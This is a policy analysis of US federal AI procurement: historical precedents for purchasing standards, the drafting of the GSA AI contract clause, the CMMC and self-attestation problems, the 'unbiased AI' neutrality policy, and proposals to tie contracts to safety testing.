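In the 1980s, the US government backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols for communication between computers, developed through international standards bodies. Many governments and large companies expected OSI to replace the incompatible systems that each computer maker sold. The Commerce Department published a federal version in 1988, and agencies had to specify it in new network purchases from August 1990.

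A network standard is worth little until other people use it, but the deadlock argument did not apply here because another open standard, TCP/IP, was already in use. The Defense Department had paid for the development of these protocols, which now run the internet, and its research network had switched to them in 1983. Universities got TCP/IP free with a popular version of the Unix operating system. A company could use TCP/IP to connect to other organizations at once, while many OSI products were late, expensive or incomplete.

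Agencies had the same incentive as private buyers. They could satisfy the mandate by buying equipment that could run OSI, and then run TCP/IP on it. Suppliers could see that their biggest OSI customer was not using OSI. In 1995 the government revised the standard and stopped requiring OSI.

The government's purchasing rule generated orders for OSI products but did not get people to use them. Private buyers did not adopt OSI as a whole because doing so would have cut them off from the people they wanted to reach. Parts of OSI that were useful on their own did survive, and secure websites still rely on a certificate format that came out of the same standards effort.

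The California city policies supported a certification that was already pulling ahead, while the networking mandate went against the standard that was gaining ground. Government purchasing can perhaps tip a market when customers have not yet settled on a standard, but it may not be enough once they have chosen a different one.

### The Orange Book for trusted computers

The Orange Book, formally the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, is a closer precedent for AI safety because it concerned security testing. The Defense Department first published it in 1983. It set out increasingly strict security levels. A computer at level C2 had to identify each user, control access to files and keep a record of security events. At A1, the highest level, the maker also had to support the design with formal mathematical methods. A center run by the National Security Agency evaluated products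 against the criteria.

Officials hoped that a common set of criteria would lead computer makers to build security into the products they sold to everyone. A 1987 policy required agencies to bring many systems that handled sensitive information up to the criteria's C2 level by 1992. The plan partly worked, and user accounts, access controls and audit logs became normal in commercial operating systems. It is hard to say how much of this the government caused, because any company whose employees shared a computer had its own reasons to want these features.

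The higher levels never became widely used. An evaluation could take years and applied to one version of a product in one configuration, so the maker might be selling a newer version by the time the rating arrived. The C2 rating that Windows NT received in 1995 covered a machine that was not connected to a network, and few businesses wanted such a machine by then.

Private buyers also had different security concerns from the military, which mainly wanted to stop secrets from leaking to people without clearance. The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses cared more about integrity, meaning that nobody could alter records fraudulently or by mistake. A bank, for example, wants its account balances to be correct but does not classify the accounts as Secret or Top Secret.

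Even the government was an unreliable customer for the strongest products. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent years building a system intended for A1. The company canceled it in 1990, when it was nearly ready to ship, because it did not expect enough customers. Agencies had asked for high security, but they also wanted current features and low prices. By the end of the 1990s, an international scheme called the Common Criteria was replacing the Orange Book.

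### Five conditions for a spillover

The table compares the four cases on five conditions that seem to matter.

| Condition | LEED | Section 508 | OSI | Orange Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A usable standard without an entrenched rival | Yes | Mostly | No, because TCP/IP was already in use | At first, but it suited networked computers poorly |
| Cheap verification | Yes, with about $2,500 in fees | Yes, but vendors mostly check themselves | No, because products from many makers had to work together | No |
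| Shared production | Yes, the same professionals serve cities and private developers | Often, when agencies buy ordinary software | Partly | Yes at lower levels, rarely at the highest |
| Private demand | Yes, in higher rents | Some, partly from legal risk | Little | Little above the basic features |
| A stable requirement that the government follows | Yes, during the study | Stable, but unevenly followed | No | Not at the higher levels |

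These conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are a rough, untested guide. Only the LEED case has a measured effect on private buyers. A requirement can also spread without meeting all five conditions. If a supplier makes the same product for everyone, private customers get the improvement whether they want it or not.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has no existing standard equivalent to LEED. Each large developer has written its own safety framework, and the government's framework for testing new models is secret. There is also no entrenched rival like the one that defeated OSI, so an early and public government standard could still attract the industry. The market for outside audits may have the deadlock that Simcoe and Toffel describe. Specialists hesitate to build an auditing business around a few possible clients, and developers can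 say there are too few qualified auditors to hire. A federal requirement would guarantee auditors some work.

Officials risk choosing a standard too early or choosing a bad one. Simcoe and Toffel warn that a purchasing policy can lock a market into the government's preferred standard, particularly if companies designed that standard to avoid stricter regulation. The large AI developers have been helping to shape the government's testing arrangements. Requirements that describe a practice in general terms, such as outside testing before release, would be easier to update than a fixed list of tests.

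Keeping evaluations current with new versions, already a problem for the Orange Book, is harder in AI because developers release several models a year and can change filters between releases. CAISI has completed dozens of assessments, which suggests that evaluation need not take years, though a short one may miss a great deal. A requirement for documents would be easier to verify and to spread, but it would have the same weakness as the accessibility template.

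Frontier AI compares well on shared production, because government and commercial products usually share a base model. In California, each private building developer had to decide separately to build to LEED, whereas an AI developer makes one decision for millions of customers. Its competitors would still need a government contract of their own or some other reason to follow, and the California study offers little help in predicting what a handful of rival companies would do.

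Landlords could recover the cost of LEED through higher rents. A bank will pay for an AI model that gives accurate answers and keeps its data private, but it gains almost nothing if the model refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Businesses in the 1980s were in a similar position with the Orange Book, which addressed a serious danger that mostly affected others. Private demand could grow if insurers or courts made customers pay for failures in the models they use. Otherwise, government is asking developers to supply a public benefit that their other customers have little reason to fund.

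Incident reporting is more promising, because a company that has built its services around a model wants to know when the model has behaved dangerously elsewhere. The practice is also fairly cheap and leaves the developer with a working reporting system. Its main weakness is that an agency may not know about the incidents a developer leaves out.

**A stable requirement.** Developers have reason to doubt that any federal AI requirement will last. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order and, in the same week, the 1965 hiring order that Miller studied, which had been in place for almost 60 years. A developer that expects a rule to disappear will choose the cheapest temporary way to comply, perhaps by hiring consultants to prepare its reports instead of building a team. It would then lose little by stopping when the rule ended.

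## Whether requirements survive drafting and enforcement

Officials may weaken a purchase condition before it takes effect, and they may not check compliance afterwards. The General Services Administration (GSA) published two drafts of its AI clause in 2026 and took comments on both, so outsiders can follow what happened to each requirement.

GSA released the first draft of the AI clause on March 6 as part of a routine update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the agency then postponed the clause to the next update and gave commenters until April 3. It published a rewritten draft on June 17 and issued the final version on September 28, with an effective date of October 19. The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that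 GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule in an update on November 6, three updates later than it first intended.

### The March draft

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applied to any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities," a term it did not define. It banned foreign AI systems, including any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the government, objected that nobody could tell what counted as an American system. A US company might, for example, run its model on servers abroad or have half its staff there. The coalition warned that a broad reading could exclude many good products and give foreign regulators an excuse to restrict US exporters.

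The draft also gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies." A vendor would have had to drop a usage restriction or switch off a filter that blocked an agency's request. But the draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its weights, so any refusals trained into the model could have stayed. The agency and the vendor could also agree to rewrite this part of the clause for a particular order, so an agency that was content with a vendor's limits could have kept them.

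*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Burr & Forman, connects these terms with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA published the draft a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. However, the clause is dated February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked for "any lawful use" language in January, so GSA may have written the terms before the dispute escalated.

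Venable, another law firm, asked in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) what would happen if a vendor and an agency disagreed about whether a purpose was lawful. It also questioned GSA's authority to impose the clause. The schedule is for buying on commercial terms, and a contracting officer needs a waiver to add terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice.

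### From the March draft to the September clause

The table compares the main terms of the March draft with the final version.

| Term | March draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and directly handles government data |
| Foreign systems | A complete ban | A duty to make the most use of US-run systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
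| Refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's own policies | GSA deleted this term in June and does not appear to have restored it |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected security incident | Within 72 hours, if the incident affects the model and may affect government data |
| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Human oversight | A detailed summary of the system's steps and sources | "Commercially reasonable means" of oversight and a summary of recorded steps |
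| Government testing | Allowed at any time, including for safety | Still allowed, including for safety |

GSA removed the no-refusal term in the June draft, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft also dropped the license for any lawful purpose. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) describes the June license as limited to the purposes of the contract. None of the changes that lawyers and reporters have described in the September clause would restore the no-refusal term.

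The final clause still overrides any vendor policy or commercial agreement that conflicts with it, but without the broad license, an ordinary usage restriction is less likely to conflict. An agency could still negotiate an "any lawful use" term separately, as the Pentagon has done.

GSA also dropped the ban on foreign systems in June. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA replaced it with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate. In September GSA relaxed the rules further for open models. A contractor does not have to pass the foreign-control requirements on to the supplier of a model whose design, weights, code and data are all public. This exception does not apply if only the weights are public.

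The June draft narrowed the scope to large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind Claude and ChatGPT. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) notes that the draft exempted models inside common commercial products, such as word processors. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents the app industry, welcomed the narrower scope, while PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, wanted it clarified further. The final clause does not apply to a contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own back-office work. But FedScoop reports that it covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, so it may apply to some products the June draft would have exempted.

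GSA changed the rules for suppliers the most. In March it proposed holding the contractor responsible for any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if the contractor had no agreement with that company. In June it wrote four companion clauses, for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. PSC called these obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a contractor is using it. In a comment quoted by FedScoop, Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

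GSA largely took Nvidia's advice. The final clause covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model only to the extent that they handle government data (Mondaq, 2026). If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own machines and the developer never receives government data, the clause may not bind the developer.

The deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, but fewer incidents must now be reported. The June draft covered incidents at any contractor or third party that handled government data, even if the data was unaffected. The September clause covers only incidents that affect the model used for the contract and potentially compromise government data. The theft of a model's weights from the developer's research computers might not have to be reported if the thief didn't touch an agency's data. GSA also reduced duplicate paperwork by accepting reports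 that a vendor files under FedRAMP, the government's cloud-security program, if they contain much the same information.

The requirement to report weakened safeguards changed little during drafting. A vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers less accurate. An integrator would have to rely on the model's developer to learn of such a change.

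GSA also made the oversight terms easier to meet. In March it proposed requiring a system to summarize its steps, explain why it had routed a request to a particular model, and link to all its sources. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the June version, arguing that integrators cannot compel a developer to disclose a model's steps. The final clause requires a summary of the steps the system records, but MeriTalk notes that the summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. An official might see that an AI agent had searched a database and drafted a letter, but not why it chose that database.

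GSA kept the right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors it chooses. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but worries that another item on the list, "unsolicited ideological content," could mean very different things to different people. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes her as saying that the government is "moving in the right direction" but that some of the language is still alarming. GSA also strengthened its power to suspend models. The drafts let it suspend a model until the vendor fixed any performance problems, but the final clause lets it suspend a model at any time.

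### Terms that reach the developer's own work

Most of the September clause protects government data. Vendors must keep that data separate from other customers' data, store it in approved places, delete it when the contract ends, and not train models on it without permission. The incident and supplier rules are now meant to protect government data too.

The oversight and testing terms apply to the system the agency receives. Under the March wording, the government could test a system "as deployed and configured for government users." Such tests can find faults in the government version, but they happen after delivery and may reveal little about how the model behaves for other customers.

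Four of the final terms do affect how a developer builds or tests its models, or what it must disclose about that work:

- The vendor must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to be accurate and objective. GSA used this duty to replace most of its terms on political neutrality.
- The vendor must provide documents and testing methods related to neutrality on request.
- It must report changes that weaken safeguards.
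- It must disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet that government's requirements.

The duty to be accurate covers training, but "reasonable efforts" is vague, and developers already want accurate models. The request for documents may not lead to new testing either, because in March GSA asked only for existing commercial documentation.

The notice about safeguards is more promising. A developer that has to report weaker safeguards may hesitate to weaken them, and an agency that learns of the change can suspend the model. But the developer can report the change up to a week after making it, and private customers using the same model might not hear about it.

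The disclosure about foreign governments could include safeguards that a developer added to comply with the EU's AI rules. The clause does not prohibit such changes, but a developer might fear that officials will hold them against it.

### Dilution or repair

The March draft did not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders test a model before its release or protect its weights, so GSA removed no such requirements when it narrowed the draft. The changes mainly fixed flaws. The no-refusal term would have weakened safeguards on government systems, and the ban on foreign components might have excluded good products without making the remaining ones safer.

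Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights group, said the final version of the rule protected government data better than the drafts had. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements but thought some terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

At least one change made the clause better at serving its main purpose. Tillipman had proposed protecting records that reveal how the government works, even if no single record does so alone, and GSA adopted a similar definition. For example, a single log entry showing that someone used a model at 3 p.m. reveals very little, but a month of entries might show that an agency had started investigating a particular company.

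The clause's rules on suppliers and incidents were weakened, and any later safety condition would depend on those rules. If GSA required outside testing but left the supplier rules alone, the requirement might not cover a developer that sold through a cloud company and never handled government data. GSA would also have to broaden the incident rules to get reports of dangerous behavior that did not threaten government data.

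The drafting of this clause is weak evidence of how an expensive safety condition would fare, because companies mostly objected to the terms on data, intellectual property, suppliers and paperwork. They would probably fight harder against a condition that delayed their releases, as they did when the White House proposed a 90-day early-access period and then settled for 30 days.

### Getting vendors to accept the clause and comply with it

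GSA can put heavy pressure on schedule contractors to accept new terms. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is about to Start* (2026), written while the March draft was pending, explains that GSA sends contractors a "mass modification" and gives them 60 days to accept it. The agency rarely grants exceptions and can decline to extend the contracts of companies that do not accept. A reseller with hundreds of products on the schedule could lose its whole contract by rejecting one AI clause.

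The same pressure also applies to the large developers' products, because GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025. However, these developers depend far less on federal sales than many resellers do.

Once a contractor has accepted the clause, GSA relies heavily on what the contractor reports. The contractor can demonstrate compliance by passing the terms on to its subcontractors, collecting signed statements from them and keeping records of its own checks. It can also use existing audit or certification documents. It must report a material violation within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of it, so a contractor that does not look for violations may have nothing to report.

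GSA can end a contract for a breach and make the vendor pay some of the cost of removing the system. The final clause caps that payment at 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The cap covers only removal costs, so a vendor that knowingly made false claims could still owe much more under the False Claims Act. Losing future business would also matter more to a frontier developer than $500,000.

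### FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

FedRAMP, a federal program that grew from guidance into law, shows how a security standard can become a real condition of sale. It depends less on a vendor's promises than the GSA clause does, because an outside assessor examines a cloud service before it is authorized. Agencies can then reuse the results.

Developers could still sell to agencies before they had their own authorization. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited. Relying on the cloud company's authorization makes sense for a rule about servers, since the cloud company runs them. A rule about how a developer tests its models or protects their weights would have to require the developer's own authorization,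 even for sales through a cloud company.

The Pentagon turned its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) from a standard into a contract requirement, but suspended outside assessments before they became routine. It completed the basic rules in October 2024 and issued the contracting rule in September 2025. In the first phase, contractors assess their own security. From November 10, 2026, many contractors that hold sensitive information, such as technical drawings, would have needed certification by an accredited outside assessor. A later phase would have added government assessors for some of the most sensitive work.

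On July 13, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments four months before they were due to begin. Officials may now require only self-assessments under the program, although the underlying security standard remains in force (National Law Review, *CMMC Phase 2*, 2026). They must also remove the stricter assessment terms from existing contracts (Mondaq, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*, 2026). In September, the Pentagon made the suspension a binding purchasing instruction, which remains in effect until officials rescind it or write it into the permanent rules (department memo, Tenaglia, 2026).

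The Pentagon wanted to buy faster and attract small companies. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) quotes a department memo calling the burdens on contractors "significant and often prohibitive." MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives an estimated cost for a small business of $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. These figures may describe different kinds of companies, but if they are roughly comparable, removing the outside assessor saves only about a third of the cost, and most of the expense is in meeting the standard and documenting compliance.

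Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also argued that an assessment captures only one moment and that "compliance doesn't equal security." This is a fair criticism of any annual or one-time certificate, particularly one for an AI model that its developer keeps updating. But it does not show that self-assessment is better, because a contractor's own assessment also captures one moment, and the contractor has more reason to overlook a problem.

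Certification may partly outlast the requirement. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey of defense contractors in which 78.2% were continuing toward certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, although 39.5% were undecided. Redspin, which conducted the survey, sells CMMC assessments, so it has an interest in showing continued demand. The survey also took place within months of the suspension, when many companies had already paid for the work and could expect the requirement to return.

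A Pentagon task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### The weakness of self-attestation

In self-attestation, a supplier certifies its own compliance. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which in 2024 proposed outside auditors for the riskiest AI systems, considered this a weak way to enforce a requirement. The supplier decides how strictly to read the standard and how hard to look for failures, and it could lose the contract if it reports a poor result. The buyer may not discover a false or careless statement until something goes wrong. The Justice Department's allegations against Illumina, for example, covered sales over seven years.

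Self-attestation costs little, however, and it creates a written statement that a whistleblower can challenge. It works best for facts that leave little room for interpretation, such as whether outside testers had access to a model before its release. But even this light enforcement may not last. OMB, for example, rescinded its attestation rule for software suppliers.

The government's testing rights under the GSA clause could make some attestations easier to check. An agency could send the model the same set of dangerous requests every week and see whether it began to answer more of them. If it did, and the vendor had not reported a change, the agency would have reason to investigate. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could help design such tests.

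An agency can't use this method to check how a developer protects its weights or whether it tests models before using them internally. It would need an assessor with access to the developer's staff, computers and records. The Pentagon's experience suggests that suppliers will attack such assessments as slow and expensive, and that a buyer in a hurry may agree.

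## Purchase conditions on the political neutrality of models

GSA's requirement of "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy comes from a wider policy on political bias, which covers most civilian federal purchases of language models and some military ones. The policy sets the only condition on model behavior that the US government has applied across agencies, so it offers a rare chance to trace such a condition from the president to a developer's product.

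### The 2025 order and OMB's instructions

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

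That last exception lets a vendor meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure. For example, a developer whose standing instructions tell its model how to handle abortion may be able to show users those instructions instead of deleting them.

OMB's director turned the order into instructions for agencies that December, in a memo known as M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dropped the words "such as DEI" and required terms on both principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. The memo exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licenses, and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Agencies must ask the vendor for

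- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the test results;
- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that plans a more sensitive use can ask for much more information, including the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. A vendor that adapts another company's model may have to disclose what it changed.

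The memo also directs agencies to label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment. This label helps an agency end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, in which case the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the system. The label also strengthens any later case under the False Claims Act.

Withholding payment is a weak threat when the product is almost free. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract. Triple damages on the Grok price would be $1.26 per agency. The costs of removal, civil penalties for false claims and the loss of later contracts at full price would matter much more to these companies.

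### From the memo to agency contracts

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) followed on May 8, with a clause for purchases in which AI is a predominant part of the work. A vendor must keep the system's default answers from favoring any party, ideology or viewpoint, test for bias, and recheck the system every year. If officials find systematic bias, the vendor has to fix it at its own expense. If the vendor doesn't fix it in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations, which other agencies may consult.

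The clause binds subcontractors at every tier, so it formally applies to a developer that sells only through an integrator. But OMB conceded in its memo that what an agency can learn or change through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The Energy clause also excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run the national laboratories. The department said that applying the policy to research was complicated and promised further guidance.

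The Department of Housing and Urban Development has issued its own instruction on buying AI, which HUD says implements the same principles.

The Pentagon issued its version on October 20, more than seven months after OMB's deadline and almost 15 months after the order. John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, sent the memo to acquisition leaders (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’*). Its three attachments are a form on which the buying office chooses what documents to require, standard wording for solicitations, and standard wording for contracts. According to MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to violate the principles. The response may be an explanation or a plan instead of a corrected model. Compliance with the policy is mandatory, but officials can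 adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

It is unclear how much of the military's AI the templates cover. According to The Vanguard USA, OMB exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them, and the published account of the templates omits what the Pentagon decided. The templates may therefore not cover the agreements for classified networks. Those networks would still be subject to the national security memorandum of June 2026, which bars defense and intelligence agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias," according to Crowell & Moring.

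### The case for neutrality and the trouble with measuring it

The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and a chatbot that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order's aim as protecting Americans from biased outputs.

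There is a reasonable case for requiring the models that government buys to be politically neutral. An agency that asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers wants an accurate one, and taxpayers of every party pay for the system. Critics doubt that officials can define and measure neutrality, or that they will apply the standard evenly, but few object to buying accurate models.

FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* cites a Stanford paper that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible." Officials can still measure some kinds of bias. OMB and the Energy Department both mention "prompt pairs," in which a tester sends two matching requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting more immigration and one for an essay supporting less. A model that writes one essay but refuses the other, or fills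 only one with warnings, is treating the two sides differently.

Testing a model's neutrality with pairs of opposing requests requires someone to choose the pairs. A model asked to argue that vaccines cause autism, and then that they do not, should not treat the two claims as equally sound, because the truth-seeking principle requires it to follow the evidence. In other cases, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, an official and a vendor may disagree about whether the question is one of fact or viewpoint. OMB's memo does not say whether truth-seeking or ideological neutrality prevails when the two conflict.

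Objectivity is harder to define for military uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the Pentagon's "model objectivity" criterion by saying that "social ideology" has no place in his department. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees that the military needs factually accurate answers. But in the institute's *Tech leader*, he asks what objectivity would mean when a model judges an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first.

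A vague standard also gives officials room to enforce it selectively. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined a coalition in telling OMB that Grok violated the order. The coalition's examples included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and apparent skepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh," but Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action. The Department of War has put Grok for Government on its GenAI.mil platform. The government version may behave better than the public one, but outsiders have no test results to show whether it does.

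The government tried to drive Anthropic out of federal business over two usage restrictions, while Hickok found no penalty for a model whose public version had produced Holocaust-denial talking points.

The Pentagon's templates may repeat the problem. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the templates' broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies new to government work. A large developer can afford staff to argue about a disputed answer within 15 business days, but a startup may decide that the contract is not worth the effort. Tillipman, who welcomed GSA's removal of most of its references to the principles, told Will that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually."

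### What developers have changed

There is little evidence that the policy has changed any model. Developers were already working on political bias for reasons unrelated to federal contracts. The order's example of altered historical figures matches the behavior of Google's Gemini. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024 after public ridicule, 17 months before Trump signed the order. OpenAI told its models to take an objective point of view by default in a February 2025 revision of its published behavior guidelines, after Trump took office but five months before the order.

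The timing fits better for two evaluations of political bias. OpenAI published one for ChatGPT in October 2025, and Anthropic published one for Claude, using paired prompts, in November. Both came after the order and shortly before OMB asked for this kind of evidence. The companies may have been preparing for federal buyers, but they also had millions of private users with different politics and had worked on the problem before. Both evaluations covered models that the public uses, so any resulting fixes would have reached everyone.

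xAI's documentation has not clearly improved. According to Hickok, the company released Grok 4 without a system card and published a model card later. In that card, xAI acknowledged political bias but did not meaningfully explain how it was reducing it, and the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". OMB's memo would not necessarily have required more, since it sets no minimum level of detail.

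This should not be surprising, because most of what agencies ask for requires little extra work from a large developer. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo only requires vendors to explain how they build, train and modify their models, and does not prohibit any particular model. The large developers already publish usage policies and model cards. The Energy clause goes further by requiring neutral answers, but it covers only the system the department receives, so a developer could probably comply by giving the government version different standing instructions.

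Some people nevertheless expect the policy to affect commercial models. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in FedScoop that US developers would lose foreign customers who do not want models shaped by another government's whims. That would happen only if developers changed the models they share between government and commercial customers, or if customers could not tell whether they had. The Association for Competitive Technology was also worried about these shared models. It asked GSA to make clear that the principles do not cover the ordinary training data choices every developer has to make, since those choices affect every version of a model.

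### Whether neutrality took the place of safety

The Pentagon's strategy made objectivity a main criterion and also treated testing as an obstacle to speed. This is the best support for the view that political aims pushed safety out of federal purchasing, but the department would probably have cut testing even without the objectivity criterion, because it wanted models faster.

The civilian record is more mixed. OMB's April 2025 purchasing memo, which the White House (2025) promoted as a way to cut bureaucracy, required independent evaluation of AI systems, according to Hickok. M-26-04 lets vendors supply their own results, but it states that it complements the earlier memo, so it did not repeal that requirement. A busy contracting officer may still collect the vendor's documents and skip the independent evaluation.

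The other reading is that agencies have created contract terms that a later administration could use for safety. Parts of the Energy clause already serve that purpose. Officials can ask what adversarial testing a developer performed before deployment, and the vendor must give advance notice of material safety policy changes that are likely to affect the answers the government receives. The clause classes both duties as material. The table shows how far agencies would have to extend the existing terms to cover safety.

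| Contract tool | What it covers now | What a condition on the developer would add |
|---|---|---|
| Documents (Energy) | Bias tests and any adversarial testing already done | A duty to test for dangerous capabilities |
| Notice of changes (Energy) | Changes likely to affect the government's outputs | Changes that make the model more dangerous for anyone |
| Government testing (GSA) | Bias, truthfulness and safety of the system it buys | Access before the public release |
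| Flow-down (Energy) | Subcontractors at every tier | Little, if the developer accepts the term |
| Penalties (Energy) | Withheld payment, suspension and possible termination | Little, if the new duty is also material |

The tools for passing on and enforcing a condition are nearly ready, but the conditions do not require developers to do anything about safety. Under the Energy clause, a developer that had done no adversarial testing could truthfully say so and would not, for that reason alone, have broken the disclosure term. GSA's March draft had a similar imbalance. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), the draft let the agency test for safety, but the ground it gave for suspension or termination was failure to meet the neutrality principles.

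An agency could make some use of these procedures without a new order. A footnote in M-26-04 allows agencies to consider vendors' disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, if the solicitation includes a relevant scoring factor. An official could therefore give points now for well-documented safety testing. In its letter, the Energy Department already tells its buyers to include criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability," though it does not specify how many points they should carry.

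The neutrality policy is weaker evidence that agencies could get developers to adopt costly safety practices, because agencies mostly asked for documents that developers had already written and behavior that a developer can adjust for one customer. Part of the policy is also temporary. OMB's memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the director extends it. The executive order has no end date, and the Energy letter remains in force until the department replaces or cancels it.

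## Proposals to make contracts conditional on safety testing

No US agency is known to require developers to pass a safety test before selling frontier models to the government. Lawmakers and policy groups have proposed several ways to impose this requirement or a similar one. The proposals differ in which developers they cover, what those developers must do, who checks compliance, and what happens to a developer that fails.

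### A Senate bill on reporting to the Pentagon

On September 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover companies that meet two conditions. A company must have or be seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did.

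The first test may be narrower than it looks. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier developers had ceilings of $200 million each, but federal records show only about $2 million committed to OpenAI's. All four developers pass if a contract is "worth" its ceiling, but some may not if only committed money counts. The second test covers integrators that build on a large developer's model, but not a startup that trains its own model for less than $1 billion.

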